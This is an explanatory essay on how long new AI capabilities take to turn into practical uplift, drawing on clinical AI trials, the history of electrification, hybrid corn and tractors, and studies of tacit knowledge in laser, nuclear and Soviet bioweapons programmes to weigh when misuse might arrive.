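# Diffusion lag: why gains in AI capability may take years to become practical help, and what that means for the timing of misuse

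## From what a model can do to what a person can do with it

Diffusion lag is the time between a technology first working and people putting it to practical use. For many technologies that economists have studied, from improved seed to washing machines, the lag has lasted years and sometimes decades. It matters for the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) because developers and governments test AI models for dangerous skills, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A high score on such a test does not show how soon anyone could do real harm with the model. Some researchers expect it to take years. Others think that AI spreads faster than older technologies did, or that a single early user would be enough to cause harm.

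A model can score well on a test without giving its users much practical help. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All of them could consult their usual reference works, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. Graders who did not know which doctors had GPT-4 marked the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 on its own, using a prompt the researchers had refined beforehand, scored 92%. There is a similar gap in laboratory biology. Models beat experts on written benchmarks, but in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and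 colleagues, 2026), a trial with 153 novices, 5.2% of those with AI completed the core work, compared with 6.6% of those without.

*Capability* is what an AI system can do under test conditions, here the 92%. *Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other tools they already have, here two percentage points. The doctors' other tools were a search engine and a medical reference work, which is a harder standard to beat than a doctor with nothing.

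It is uncertain why the doctors gained so little from the model. They may have asked it badly, clung to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial tested none of these explanations, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out. The test itself also accounts for part of the gap, because clinicians had already gathered and summarised the facts of each case, which is a good share of a doctor's job. A later trial suggests that much of the rest lay in how the doctors and the model worked together. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same cases with a customised version of GPT-4 that made its own assessment, compared it with the doctor's and commented on where they disagreed. Doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%, and those who answered first and then consulted it scored 82%, up from 75% before they had seen any AI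 output. A more capable model is unlikely to explain why these doctors gained more than those in the earlier trial, because the AI alone scored about 90%, no higher than before. Reviews published in 2026 also find that doctors do better on average with AI at several diagnostic tasks, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), though the size of the benefit varies widely and publication bias may exaggerate it.

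### Invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion

Economists divide the path from idea to use into stages. *Invention* is when a method first works. *Innovation* is when somebody turns it into a usable product, though the economist Bronwyn Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, uses the word only for a product's first public use. *Adoption* is when one user takes up the product, and *diffusion* is its spread through the people and organisations that could use it. The stages overlap because makers keep improving a product as users report problems.

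Each stage calls for its own kind of evidence. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan matches AI capabilities with benchmarks, products with uplift studies, early adoption with surveys, and the later adaptation of whole organisations with economic indicators. Much confusion comes from using evidence about one stage to answer questions about another. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) object in particular to treating a product's release as diffusion. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people within a day, but almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day.

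That figure dates from 2025. OpenAI then built a switch into GPT-5 that chose the thinking mode automatically, and use of that mode rose sharply. The change brought a better tool to millions of people who had been slow to discover it themselves.

### Five delays at one clinic network

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in Nairobi, staffed largely by clinical officers, who complete three years of training and a supervised internship year. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's experience with an AI tool that checks these officers' decisions. That experience shows what can delay a willing user once a capable model exists.

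A user must first get *access*. In the past this alone could take years. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that households put off getting dial-up internet until computers became cheaper. For Penda, access was easier than the steps that followed. In February 2024 it added a button to its patient record system that any clinician could click to get a language model's comments on the visit in progress.

Next the user must *learn that the tool is useful*. Penda's quality team checked 100 of the model's responses, rated 85 of them better than neutral and found none harmful. Yet clinicians used the button in only about 60% of visits and often disregarded correct advice. This reluctance can be reasonable. Hall observes that people are usually deciding whether to adopt a tool now or wait, rather than whether to adopt it at all. The effort of learning a new tool comes at the start and can't be recovered,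 while the benefit is uncertain, so waiting for better information has value.

*Learning to use the tool* takes longer. In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a version that ran in the background of every visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. For the first month, clinicians left red warnings unresolved almost as often as colleagues whose software recorded the warnings but didn't display them. Some usually wrote up a visit afterwards, when the patient might already have collected the medicine. Penda coached clinicians to write notes during the visit, appointed respected colleagues at each clinic to demonstrate the tool, and told each clinician how their record compared with their peers'.

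Somebody also has to *adapt the tool to local conditions*. Penda's staff wrote Kenyan guidelines and their own clinics' practices into the model's instructions. Early versions still called for patient history details that the clinics did not routinely collect and tests they could not perform. The staff also had to decide how serious a problem must be to turn the signal red, since clinicians who see too many alarms stop reading them.

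Finally, a technology needs *complements*, such as skills, equipment or new ways of organising work, before it becomes useful. Penda had kept electronic records since 2017 and had already tried a simpler system of automatic reminders. It also needed engineers, because the new tool became too slow to help when many clinicians used it at once. The team rebuilt the software until answers arrived in under three seconds on average. Hall puts more weight on complementary investment and learning than on the purchase price, especially where a technology requires people to reorganise their work.

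The order is a simplification, since Penda worked on several of these at once. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by independent doctors who read a sample of the records. OpenAI funded the study, chose those doctors and helped write the paper. If fewer errors count as a practical effect, the lag was a little over a year from the first version. It had not ended when the study closed if patients must notice the effect. Among those treated with the tool's help, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. Penda was also an unusually well-prepared user, with years of digital records, a quality team and the model's developer as a partner.

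Some of what a user has to learn is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people acquire by practice or from one another and can hardly put into instructions, such as a nurse's sense that a quiet child is seriously ill. Hong and colleagues argue that biology benchmarks, which test facts and short tasks on a screen, do not measure hands-on tacit knowledge at all. If such knowledge passes only from person to person, the user of a model trained on every manual will still lack it. Arguments that weapons are hard to build from published instructions depend heavily on this point. The Penda study offers some evidence, though, that software can teach some habits through feedback. Over its course, the share of visits in which a clinician's first entries set off a red warning fell from 45% to 35%, so clinicians were avoiding mistakes before the tool pointed them out. A study of medical records cannot show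 whether that kind of learning extends to skills of hand and eye.

### The adoption curve

Suppose that other clinics follow Penda. A graph of the share that have taken up the tool, plotted over time, is an *adoption curve*, and it usually has the shape of a stretched S: slow at first, steep in the middle and flat at the end. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted such curves to American farmers' use of a new kind of seed. The standard formula is the logistic function:

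F(t) = 1/(1+exp(-k(t-T)))

F(t) is the share of users who have adopted by time t, and exp is the exponential function. T is the date by which half have adopted, and k sets how steep the curve is. This share grows at the rate kF(1-F), which is greatest at T and small when almost no one or almost everyone has adopted.

With time in years, the share rises from 12% to 88% in four years if k is 1 and in eight if k is 0.5. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) used the same measure of speed to compare farming districts. Household goods have varied far more. According to Hall, the washing machine took over 40 years to go from a quarter of American homes to three quarters, while the video recorder took fewer than ten. Those times imply a k of roughly 0.05 for the washing machine and above 0.2 for the video recorder.

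The formula assumes that everyone eventually adopts. Griliches allowed a lower ceiling because hybrid seed settled at 30 to 60% of the corn acreage in the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where it was not profitable on the poorer land. The curve also depends on what counts as adoption. Narayanan's slides cite estimates that 40% of American adults were using generative AI but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

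Two different processes produce the same S-shaped adoption curve. In one, users differ in how much they would gain, and each adopts once that gain exceeds a falling cost. In the other, everyone would gain equally, but people adopt as they hear about the technology from one another. For misuse, this means that a small group with an unusually strong motive may adopt early if gains drive adoption, while a secretive group with few contacts may adopt late if word of mouth does.

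The midpoint T describes the typical user and can be a poor guide to when the first users adopt. One user in a hundred has adopted 4.6 years before T if k is 1, and more than nine years before T if k is 0.5. For a given midpoint, then, slower spread means that the earliest users adopt further ahead of everyone else. These results follow from the formula, but a fitted curve is least reliable at its ends. Griliches dated the arrival of hybrid corn in a district from the year it covered a tenth of the corn acreage, so we can learn little from his dates about the first farmer to try it.

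### From slow spread to late misuse

The argument for a delay in misuse starts from the history of *general-purpose technologies*, such as electricity, which many industries use and which prompt further inventions. These have taken a long time to bring large benefits because people had to learn to use them, adapt them to local conditions and develop missing complements. On this argument, AI's users face the same obstacles, including users who want to do harm. Those users often have less money and fewer colleagues to learn from. So when a model first shows a dangerous capability on a test, years should pass before it gives them much uplift.

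Narayanan and Kapoor, the best-known advocates of the slow-diffusion view, write that AI's risks, like its benefits, arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. But in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they explain that the speed of diffusion supports their argument about jobs, while their argument about misuse is a separate one for resilience, meaning defences spread across society instead of a single barrier around the technology. Somebody could therefore accept everything they say about slow adoption in workplaces and still expect AI-assisted attacks soon.

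There are several views on whether slow diffusion also delays misuse. One is that the delay will be long, because the obstacles that slowed factories and clinics are worse for a small group working in secret, especially where the work depends on tacit knowledge. Another is that AI shortens the delay. A beginner can ask a model how to use it and get advice that fits the equipment at hand. When the model works as an *agent*, carrying out a task of many steps with little human direction, the user has less to learn. A third view is that even if AI spreads slowly, harm does not depend on wide adoption, because one capable attacker can do great damage, whereas a hospital gains little from one doctor who masters a tool.

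On the fourth view, the wait is time to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its becoming widely available, for example through an *open-weight model*, whose files anyone can download, run and modify. The buffer ends once access is easy, but a diffusion lag can continue after that, and at Penda access was the easy part. If would-be attackers also have to learn, adapt and find complements, defenders have that extra time too, but if AI does those things for the attackers, defenders may have only the buffer.

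## The case that powerful technologies take years to pay off

Economists and historians have identified particular reasons why earlier technologies were slow to bring benefits, such as factories laid out for an older power source or seed that suited only one climate. It is harder to say which of these reasons also apply to AI and to people who would misuse it.

### Rebuilding the factory

The electric motor is the best-known case. The economist Paul David used it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why the many computers American companies were buying had so little visible effect on productivity. Electricity had looked just as disappointing in 1900, two decades after the invention of the light bulb. Only 3% of American homes had electric lighting then, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer,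 and ChatGPT*, an article on David's work.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories changed as they switched to electricity. Before electricity, one large steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that ran the length of each floor, just below the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft regardless of the order of the work. The whole system ran all day even if only a few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop every machine in a room.

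Factories probably began driving machines with electric motors in 1883. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. One motor drove 1,200 looms this way at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. The mill could now draw its power from a dam upriver, but nobody worked any differently. In the 1890s some firms divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. A few gave every machine its own motor, an arrangement engineers called unit drive.

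Small motors let factory owners place machines in the order in which materials moved through the plant. With no shafts overhead, cranes could carry heavy pieces anywhere, roofs could be lighter, and light and air could come in from above. A firm could add a department without rehanging the shafts in the old ones. By 1901 engineers were reporting that factories often made 20 or 30% more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The fuel savings that salesmen had first promised mattered much less. Driving machines in groups typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel was at most about 3% of production costs, so this cut total costs by less than 1%.

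Devine's figures for American manufacturing place most of the improvement in the 1920s, after motors had already become the main source of power:

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | over 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | about 78% | 322 | 75 |

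Output per hour rose by 12% in the ten years to 1919 and by 72% in the next ten. Devine thinks unit drive became the usual arrangement only after the First World War. Nobody collected figures on how factories distributed their power, so he inferred this from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of electric utilities. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) also attributes the acceleration to a new type of factory built around electric power. Electric motors probably don't explain all of it, since the American labour market was also changing and the economy of the 1920s was favourable.

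Several things slowed factories' switch to electric motors. Few owners wanted to scrap steam engines and shafts that still worked, so unit drive (a separate motor for each machine) spread mainly through new buildings. Toolmakers went on designing machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their range to individual motors. Cheap power from utilities also came late, and in 1909 factories still generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity. Even willing customers needed advice, because a motor did not raise output unless somebody rearranged the work around it. For this reason, the Detroit Edison Company offered in 1905 to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free.

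David (2000) later generalised from the case in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, arguing that the complements of a general-purpose technology, including new laws and habits, usually take decades to put in place. He adds that the benefits are not guaranteed, since firms can spend years on arrangements that turn out to be dead ends.

### Seed for each district, engines for each mine

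Farmers could switch to hybrid corn without rebuilding anything, since they planted the new seed much as they had the old. Yet some states began decades of good harvests while others had to wait, because a hybrid that did well in one area could do badly in another, and breeders had to develop suitable varieties for each.

Griliches separated this cause of delay from others by comparing when his adoption curves began in different states and districts. Adoption began later where breeders had not yet produced a hybrid suited to local conditions or seed companies had not yet begun selling there. Breeders and seed companies both went first to the places that promised the most profit. Iowa, in the heart of the Corn Belt, had nearly finished switching to hybrid corn by 1940, when Alabama had barely started. Alabama farmers had no hybrid worth buying for most of those years, so the gap was not due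 to their caution. Once good seed was on sale, how fast farmers switched depended partly on how much they stood to gain.

Suppliers therefore did most of the adapting, and they did it where customers would pay. An AI company has good reason to adapt its product for hospitals or law firms, but none to adapt it for a small group planning an attack. Such a group would have to do the work itself or find a criminal supplier.

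Cornish steam engines improved through another kind of local work, as engineers learned from one another. Mine owners in Cornwall needed engines to pump out water, but James Watt's patent restricted what they could build until it expired in 1800. They resented his terms, and some used illegal copies of his design. From 1811, *Lean's Engine Reporter* compared the performance of working engines across the district, and few of the engineers took out patents, according to the P2P Foundation's *Collective Invention of Steam Engines*.

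An engineer could try a change at one mine, and rivals could read how well it had worked before they built the next engine. Nuvolari (2004), in *Collective invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, argues that this kind of sharing between competitors was a crucial source of innovation in the early phases of industrialisation, and that historians had paid too much attention to patents. Such sharing helped engineers develop the high-pressure engine, which let steam expand inside the cylinder and so got more work out of the same coal. Steam power spread slowly elsewhere too, and came into wide use only after a long series of improvements had made it cheaper.

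The Cornish case suggests that people working in secret have to make more of the mistakes themselves, because they cannot publish their results or ask a neighbour why an engine failed. It also suggests that a legal barrier does not fully stop a technology from spreading, since some mine owners had Watt's design well before they had any right to it.

### Forty-five years, on average

Single cases may be unusual, so economists have also measured delays across many technologies. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

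*The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* estimates how late each technology reached a country from the way its use grew afterwards. For example, the paper plots the number of landline telephone calls relative to the size of the economy for six countries, including the United States, Japan and Malawi. The six lines have roughly the same shape but are shifted sideways and up or down. A line further to the right means the telephone arrived later in that country, and the size of the shift gives the *adoption lag*. A lower line means people there use the telephone less once they have it.

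Later studies with more technologies give similar averages. Comin and Martí Mestieri estimated 42 years, as quoted in *Technologies and their diffusion* (2018). *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, estimated 41 years for 31 technologies in 139 countries. The studies use much the same model and overlapping data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

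The average is also a poor guide to any one case. In Comin and Mestieri's data, the lag at the 90th percentile was ten times the lag at the 10th. The figures cover all countries, including many that were poor for most of the period, so they reflect the arrival of telephones in Malawi as much as adoption by American firms. And the samples consist of major technologies that all eventually succeeded, since there is no lag to measure for an invention that never caught on.

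Lags have also become shorter. Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. Comin and Mestieri, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), studied 25 technologies, separating when each arrived in a country from how intensively it was used. They found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get a technology, but have fallen further behind in how much they use it. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, measured how quickly countries' levels of use of a given technology converge. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

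Anyone with an internet connection can reach a leading chatbot soon after its release, so the average of 45 years for a technology to reach a country doesn't help much in forecasting AI. The gap between having a technology and using it heavily is more relevant. Comin and colleagues also found that the S-shaped logistic curve no longer fits when adoption is measured by how much people use a technology instead of how many have it.

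### Costs that come before the gains

Computers seemed to repeat the history of the motor. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". David reports that total factor productivity in the United States, the part of output that measured labour and capital do not explain, grew by 1.45% a year from 1929 to 1966 and by 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989. Economists suggested that the statistics were missing the gains, that enthusiasts had oversold the computer, or that the change would take longer than people expected. David favoured the last explanation, but argued that a long transition would itself produce some mismeasurement and disappointment.

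In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson explain how the mismeasurement arises. Suppose a firm with 100 employees takes ten of them off their normal work for a year to redesign its procedures around new software. Its sales fall by a tenth while its wage bill stays the same, so it appears less productive. But the ten employees' work has given the firm better procedures and staff who know how to use them. These assets are valuable, but national accounts mostly leave them out because nobody buys or sells them. Some years later the firm makes more with the same staff, and the statistics record the whole improvement at that later date, though part of it is a return on the earlier work. Measured productivity is therefore below the true figure at first and above it later, which gives the J shape.

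After accounting for the unmeasured investment that accompanied American computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that total factor productivity was 11.3% higher than the official figure at the end of 2004, and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017. Most of that investment accompanied software. They judged the corresponding effect for AI to be small but growing in 2018, well before ChatGPT. These estimates depend on their model because the investment is mostly missing from the accounts.

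The J-curve explains why the costs of a new technology come early and the benefits late, which supports the expectation of delay. But it also means that part of the delay is only in the measurements, because users may improve steadily for years before any official figure registers it. If a harmful group spent two years learning to work with AI, a count of attacks would not reflect its progress during that time, so a lack of attacks would not be proof that nobody was learning.

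### The argument applied to AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They think this would be true however fast the models improved, because innovation and diffusion would still take time. Their main example of slow diffusion is the factories David studied.

They also argue that developers cannot learn everything they need in the laboratory. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which supplied data to improve the software further. This took over two decades because each round had to be safe on real roads before developers could attempt a larger one. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, and privacy rules limit what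 it can share with an AI company. The learning may therefore have to happen separately in each industry, and sometimes in each firm, as corn breeders had to work separately for each district.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. Their earlier research listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or a child will suffer abuse. Most of the software used simple, decades-old statistical methods. They attribute this largely to safety, since a complex model can fail in ways that its developers did not think to test. For example, Epic, a hospital software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors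 with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had partly been detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

The sepsis tool is better evidence than the list, because a court or an insurer may keep a simple formula when a more complex one would predict no better. In that case, no useful innovation is being delayed. Penda's clinics showed that medicine is not always slow, although clinicians there still made the decisions.

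In safety-critical uses, regulators, courts and professional bodies impose caution on people who will have to answer for a failure. Unreliable tools are a problem for attackers too, because a failed attempt costs money and may attract the police, but attackers don't have to prove beforehand that a tool works and may not care whether it harms bystanders. So the claim about safety-critical uses gives little reason to expect a delay in misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor make their case about misuse on other grounds.

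Critics of the essay often point to how quickly people took up chatbots. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that instant access removed only one of many obstacles and probably made diffusion only slightly faster. Air traffic control still depends on equipment from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. The guide also notes that AI often speeds up a part of the job that earlier software had already made quick, while the remaining delay frequently comes from a regulation or some other outside constraint. AI companies appear to have noticed the problem. OpenAI now sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them fit AI into their work, much as Detroit Edison did with electric motors.

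### Waiting for a better technology

Sometimes a technology spreads slowly because early versions cannot yet do what many users need. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2018) shows this for the farm tractor. Tractors now do nearly every field job for nearly every crop, but the early ones could do only a few. They could pull a plough across open ground but were ill suited to weeding between rows of growing corn. Tractors spread rapidly among farmers whose work suited them, while other farmers waited until manufacturers had built a more versatile machine. Gross distinguishes the number of users from the number of uses. A single adoption curve for all farms mixes the two and makes farmers look more reluctant than they were.

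Many farms kept both horses and a tractor for years. In *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, Olmstead and Rhode attribute this largely to what early tractors could not do. They also analysed the shift from horses to tractors as the replacement of old equipment, and found that it came far sooner than historians had generally thought.

The adoption time for electric motors needs the same correction. Before 1885, most direct-current motors delivered less than one horsepower. In 1891, a large factory could still run its machines more cheaply on steam, so keeping a steam engine was sensible. Alternating-current motors, which went on sale in 1892, were cheap and simple, but varying their speed spoiled their performance, and many machines needed several speeds. Motors took 36 years to supply more than half of factory power if we count from 1883, but about 15 years if we count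 from 1904, by which time most engineers expected individual motors to prevail for large tools.

If earlier technologies took years to pay off mostly because organisations had to change, better AI models will do little to shorten the wait. If the delay was mostly because the technology had to mature, rapid progress in AI should bring both the benefits and the dangers sooner. A language model also starts with a much wider range of uses than an early tractor, and a new version can widen that range for every user on the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that general models have made some products, such as translation software, almost trivial to build. But they deny that this has happened for important tasks in the physical world, where conditions are hard to simulate and errors have serious consequences.

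They also answer the tractor example by arguing that technologies improve partly because people use them, so the time spent on improvement is not separate from the time spent on diffusion. Cornish engineers learned from engines that were already pumping. In 1904, some 20 years after the first factories had installed electric motors, F. B. Duncan, an engineer whom Devine quotes, was still asking toolmakers to redesign their machines completely to suit the motors. On this view, research alone could not have produced the mature technology much sooner. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, reports that they go further and argue that each round of AI progress will have to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. It also reports the objection that a system with enough general skill might move into new fields without needing much feedback from them.

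The historical record cannot settle which of these views is right, because no earlier technology could adapt itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to the whole comparison on similar grounds, arguing that gradual effects at first would not show that AI will continue to behave like past technologies. David had faced a similar objection to comparing computers with electricity, and his later work gave further evidence that the two did spread in similar ways. But computers still needed people to write the programs and reorganise the office.

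### Early users

The lags in this literature, like the midpoint of an adoption curve, are a poor guide to when the earliest users benefited. Some factories reported 20 or 30% more output in 1901, about two decades before national productivity jumped. Even earlier, in 1889, printing and publishing firms owned more than a quarter of the electric motor capacity in American manufacturing, because they needed clean rooms and steady speeds. With electric motors, the US Government Printing Office fit in 40 more presses without enlarging its building. These early benefits did not show up in national productivity figures before 1919.

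In Gross's research on tractors, farmers also adopted early tractors quickly where the machines suited the work, even if the average farm did not. A harmful task that suits current AI models could likewise become easier years before AI changes most industries. Much of the delay in electrification came from owners who wanted to keep using their old machinery, while a small firm putting up its first building could plan it around motors. A new group of attackers would have a similar advantage because it would have no old procedures to replace.

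A defender of the slow view can reply that the early users of electricity had unusual advantages. General Electric, which made electric motors, was probably the first company to use them to drive machines in groups on a large scale, at its own works in Schenectady. The Baldwin Locomotive Works, another early user, was a large engineering firm. Such companies had skilled staff and money for experiments, and they could compare results openly at meetings of engineering societies. The small firms that followed could often rely on a utility for power and, in Detroit, for engineering too. A secretive group with little money has none of these advantages unless AI can supply them.

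## The case that weapons know-how spreads slowly

A group that builds weapons in secret has to rely largely on documents, so the case for a long delay depends on how much the group can learn from them. Sociologists who studied physics laboratories and weapons programmes concluded that documents alone are seldom enough.

### Knowing without being able to tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Polanyi observes that there are "things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist can keep her balance without knowing how, and may even believe a wrong explanation. Polanyi argues that a skilled person focuses on the whole performance and relies on its parts without focusing on them, so a batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball will miss.

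Recognising something often works the same way. Medical textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but students cannot use these lists until they have practised at the bedside under a teacher.

Polanyi accepted that observers can discover some of what a skilled person does. Studies that break a movement into its parts can help in training, though the learner must still find the knack of combining them. The claim that much of what skilled people know is unwritten could therefore mean that nobody has written it down, or that nobody could. If somebody could write it down, they could also train a model on it. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi that allows for both possibilities, in which tacit knowledge is knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly".

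### Seven laboratories and one laser

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure anyone else had managed. It was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had built one before could build the simple version in a few days.

Eighteen months after the TEA laser was announced, the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their staff and later visited the North American laboratories they had learned from. Collins reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from one with a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges. Physicists had twice tried to learn from someone who knew all the details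 but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins looked back on the study and gave an example of what the written accounts left out. A circuit diagram shows that a large capacitor connects to an electrode at the top of the laser, but not how close together they must be. People working from the diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the connecting wire too long for the laser to work. Those who had visited a successful laboratory knew to build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

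The experts could not always have filled such gaps, because they themselves did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice could not make them, and Collins estimated that it lost six months and £2,000. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

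Some of the missing knowledge was secret rather than tacit. The British laboratories saw one another as competitors, and several answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing else. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove you have done something but never enough to let others do it. By the time Collins wrote, a much fuller article had appeared, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American laboratory was trying to build a laser from it. The laboratory had started by telephoning the people who wrote it. Collins did not yet know whether it would succeed, so his study leaves open how much a thorough document could achieve. He also warned that he had picked a new, experimental field, where tacit knowledge would be unusually easy to see.

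The delay for lasers was short by the standards of economic history. Within two years of the first news, several laboratories had working lasers and a few firms were selling them. But the people building them were professional physicists who could telephone the inventors.

### Copying the atomic bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi looked for the same pattern in nuclear weapons, partly by interviewing designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, the American weapons laboratories. They summarised their findings for newspaper readers in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs, had expected designing a bomb to be easy once they had the plutonium or uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought the work would be too simple. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand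 people, many working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb the Americans were about to test. The Soviet designers who set out to copy it included some of Europe's best physicists, and Stalin gave the work top priority, yet they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also began by copying the American bomb, on which several of its own scientists had worked, but it too took longer than the Manhattan Project and ended up with a significantly different design.

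These comparisons are harder to interpret than the laser study because each country also had to produce its own plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that this took a massive effort in the Soviet Union, which the war had devastated. A lack of skill can therefore explain only part of the four years. No one knows how long the Soviet designers would have taken without Fuchs's help, which may have saved them a good deal of time.

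MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that countries could lose the skill of designing nuclear weapons altogether. Designers at both laboratories insisted that their computer programs, some of which ran to a million lines, did not replace human judgement. The United States had only a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was shrinking as they retired. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented, and a later generation would have to go through something like the original invention again. Economists' adoption curves for seed or washing machines only rise and level off, but the number of people able to build a nuclear weapon could also fall.

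They wrote that nothing in the research ruled out someone building a crude device reasonably quickly by taking short cuts, as South Africa's programme did to some extent. This matters for misuse because an attacker who does not need a weapon that meets an army's standards may not need all of an army's know-how.

### Five years at Stepnogorsk

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, argues that the main barrier to making biological weapons is knowledge. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and specialised plants, whereas most of the equipment for biology has civilian uses and is sold openly. Many officials concluded that biological weapons must be easy to make. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks their mistake was to treat access to materials as the deciding factor, as they would for nuclear weapons. Her evidence comes from interviews that she and a colleague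 conducted with people who had worked in the American and Soviet bioweapons programmes, from technicians to managers.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's best examples in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* are two weapons, based on anthrax and smallpox, that one Soviet institute designed and other facilities had to produce. She writes that the producing facilities received extensive written protocols and samples of the organisms, but their staff could not make either weapon until the original designers came to help. The anthrax weapon took five years at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, where scientists from the designing institute worked beside the staff and filled the gaps in their knowledge. Three of those years went on adapting the process to the local equipment, conditions and expertise, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. Corn breeders also had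 to start again in each district, but they did not have someone else's complete instructions.

Good scientists who were new to weapons work also took years to learn it. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes Vector, an institute that the Soviet government founded in the 1970s and staffed with leading virologists from Novosibirsk. The virologists took about five years to acquire the expertise, even with weapons scientists from another facility training them. American scientists, who had nobody to learn from, told her it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough about their agents. Experience with one organism also helps little with the next, so a programme that switches organisms largely starts again.

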